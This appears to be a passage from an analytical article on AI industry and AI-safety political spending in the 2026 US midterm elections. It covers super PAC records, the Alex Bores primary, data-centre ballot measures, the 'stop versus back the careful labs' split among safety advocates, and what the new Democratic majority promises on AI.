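The populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly spend against candidates. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. The records below come from Gage and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

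| Group | Main donors | Aim | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One light federal law that overrides state laws | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
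| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, teachers' and professors' unions | Make the industry's money a liability | All 5 of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All 6 of its targets lost |

Win rates mainly reflect which races a group picks. Leading the Future gave most of its general-election money to candidates in safe seats, and it lost all three competitive races it chose. The populists' perfect record covers ten people. Counting each committee's races separately gives eleven, because both opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 Republican House seats. If each of the nine already had a 90% chance of losing (an invented figure), all nine would have lost 39% of the time without any help from the committees. Candidates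 of one party also tend to lose together in a wave election, which makes it even more likely that all nine would lose.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, and about as much against the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Gomez's defeat is the populists' best evidence that their money can change a result, though it is only one race.

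The AI industry's critics reported spending more than the industry's side for or against named candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which lists this spending, showed $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from Public First, the populists and their allies by 6 November, according to Gage. The networks' own totals are higher, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and $63 million for Public First, probably because they include other costs such as ads about issues.

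Technology billionaires gave far more through other channels. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, as its first target. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report breaches. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Beating him would warn other legislators that writing such a law might damage their careers.

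The network began spending against Bores in December 2025 and eventually spent about $8 million. Public First spent more to help him, $13.2 million by one count and about $15 million by another, but he lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, his fellow legislator Micah Lasher had 39.1%, Bores had 35% and Jack Schlossberg was third with 11%.

The defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules. According to an Axios report reposted by Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. The governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had also endorsed him.

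Bores did not clearly have more money on his side, either. The safety network outspent its rival, Leading the Future, which spent $8 million against him. But a super PAC that Bloomberg supported also spent $10 million for Lasher, bringing the total working against Bores to about $18 million, more than Public First spent for him.

Encode AI's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Bores said the attacks drew attention to AI. They may have, but more than $13 million of advertising supporting him presumably helped too, and nobody can tell how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

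Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

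Both networks then mostly stayed out of close races. HR NEWS, citing The Intercept's analysis of election filings, reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank at that point.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent money on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a count that Stan cites. The most expensive gamble was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who got 46.5% of the vote and lost.

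Public First supported candidates of both parties who favoured stricter rules. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 in California, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, but the Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. If voters had cared mainly about AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better than other Republicans in similar districts. The results don't suggest that they did, though there were too few races to rule out a small effect.

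People voted on data centres in local ballot measures. Stan and Gage count 40 of 41 measures going against the industry, while the Center for AI Safety counts 44 of 45. The dates probably explain the difference. Stan wrote on 5 November and Gage on 6 November, while the Center published its figures on 10 November and included only places that had finished counting. Each count includes one industry win, which Gage identifies as Harwood, North Dakota, so four more results, all against data centres, seem to have come in between the counts. The lists may also differ slightly in what they count as a measure.

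Either result is overwhelming, but not all the measures were bans. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on companies that want tax breaks, and other places only required approval or changed their zoning rules. Merchant's claim in *A generative election* (2026) that every measure but one was for a halt, a moratorium or a ban is therefore too strong. Cato counts 21 of the successful measures in Ohio alone. Places where many residents already oppose a data centre are also more likely to hold a vote on one, so the results overstate the opposition in a typical American town.

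### Data centres or AGI

The vote shows support for local limits on data centres, but it is weak evidence of voters' views on AGI. The Center for AI Safety does not claim a mandate for controlling advanced AI, though one would help its cause. It writes that campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills, and that it is hard to tell how much concerns about unemployment, harm to children or loss of control affected the vote. Cato, which opposes most AI regulation, similarly says AI was on many voters' minds but was not a defining issue.

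The exit poll can't settle this because NBC asked about AI and data centres together. Voters angry about electricity bills and voters who fear extinction could both have answered "major factor". Cato adds that people who gave that answer were more likely to vote for the Democrat. They may have switched because of AI, or they may already have been Democrats who had seen their party's ads about data centres.

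NBC also asked whether AI would hurt society. Cato reports that 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought it would. NDTV Profit gives a national figure of two-thirds, which looks rather high compared with the state figures. Pessimism about AI extends to states that usually vote Republican, so dislike of Trump is unlikely to explain all of it. But voters who expect AI to hurt society could be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos as easily as a superintelligence escaping human control.

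Abdul El-Sayed's Senate race in Michigan comes closest to an electoral test of a position on AGI. He won after calling for a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency to regulate AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). His victory shows that a candidate can take this position and win a competitive state in a good year for his party. But he also tied AI to jobs and affordability, so his voters may not have been thinking about loss of control.

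To measure how AGI as an issue affects the vote, researchers would have to compare districts where candidates campaigned on it with similar districts where they did not. A ballot measure on superintelligence that stated its own drawbacks would provide even better evidence. For now, opinion polls are a better guide than the election to what Americans think of AGI.

The vote could still slow AGI development for reasons most voters never considered. AI infrastructure and chip stocks fell sharply two days after the election, and Newcomer's *The Blue Tsunami Is a Victory for Democracy* attributes this to fears that data centres will cost more and take longer to build. If investors are right, in a few years companies will have less computing power for training than they had planned. But companies can build abroad, and Cato mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres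 in Malaysia.

Politicians have changed their positions on AI faster than federal policy has changed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message did not resonate at all in places where it needed to. That is a problem for advocates of a race with China, whose argument still dominates Trump's policy.

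### Stop, or back the careful

The people most worried about AGI are split between a faction that wants every company to stop developing it, including the careful ones, and a faction that wants the companies it considers most responsible to stay ahead in case nobody stops the race.

Scott Alexander made the second faction's case in a post against SURA, the strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best and supports campaigning for one. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on what companies do without a pause. He argues that if the people who care most about alignment quit, and the companies that care most stop, less careful companies will build superintelligence instead.

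As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it does. Suppose also that stopping unilaterally would double the chance of a pause to 20%, but cut the chance of survival without one by a fifth.

| Chance of survival without a pause, if careful people stay | Overall chance if they stay | Overall chance if they stop |
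|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 24% |

Someone fairly hopeful about alignment should want careful people to stay, while a pessimist should want them to stop. Alexander similarly says that SURA makes sense only on certain assumptions, such as that alignment is very unlikely to work. So this dispute about tactics is partly about how hard alignment is, on which Amodei and MIRI have disagreed all along.

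Mowshowitz thinks that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that anyone who continues needs a very good reason. He also denies that stopping would do as much damage as Alexander fears, because people who quit leading laboratories and raise the alarm "obviously" get results. For example, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, Democrats loudly demanded new regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Researchers who stay might improve a model's safety, but hardly any of them do as much for public awareness as Coxon did by leaving. Resignations would probably have less effect if they became routine.

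The quarrel became more public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published a "MisAnthropic" statement. Its signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", that it warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and that it has weakened its safety pledges. At least 80 people signed, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also signed, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary.

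Not all the signatories want a halt. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that people who favour faster progress also signed, and the list includes co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Some of them may dislike Anthropic because it is a competitor or because it asks for rules.

The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. People already disagreed in 2024 about whether Anthropic's amendments to California's SB 1047 weakened the bill or made it workable.

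The split matters for elections because Anthropic pays for much of the safety movement's campaigning, and its employees also give to the super PACs. If the faction that wants a halt persuaded those employees to quit, the movement would lose some of its richest donors. But as long as the movement takes the money, opponents can keep describing AI regulation as one company's business strategy. WYSU (2026) reports that the researcher Molly White told NPR the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

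### What the new majority promises

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the vote that the House majority must make protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology companies would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First supported, promised rules for chatbots and federal standards for generative AI.

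The majority is divided, though. Foushee and Josh Gottheimer are among the chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, but Leading the Future has endorsed Gottheimer. By September that network had also intervened in 15 Democratic primaries, mostly to help candidates it supported. Some of the winners may disappoint it. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids".

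A new federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has reminded the network's opponents of the 60-vote requirement. The network faces the same requirement because it wants Congress to override state laws. If Congress passes nothing, California and New York keep theirs. Cato expects more state laws for this reason, and fears that one state's rules could become national ones in practice.

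Since the election, members of Congress have issued more statements than legislation on frontier AI. The main exception is Lori Trahan's proposal to make the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard that states can exceed. Cato thinks a divided government could still agree on narrower subjects, such as data privacy, children's use of chatbots and autonomous weapons. Laws on these subjects would not affect how fast companies train new models.

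The investigations Markey joked about are the most practical of the promises, because committees can conduct them without the president's consent. A committee could demand records of the delays and waiting periods that companies have announced, or the evidence of accelerating research that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.
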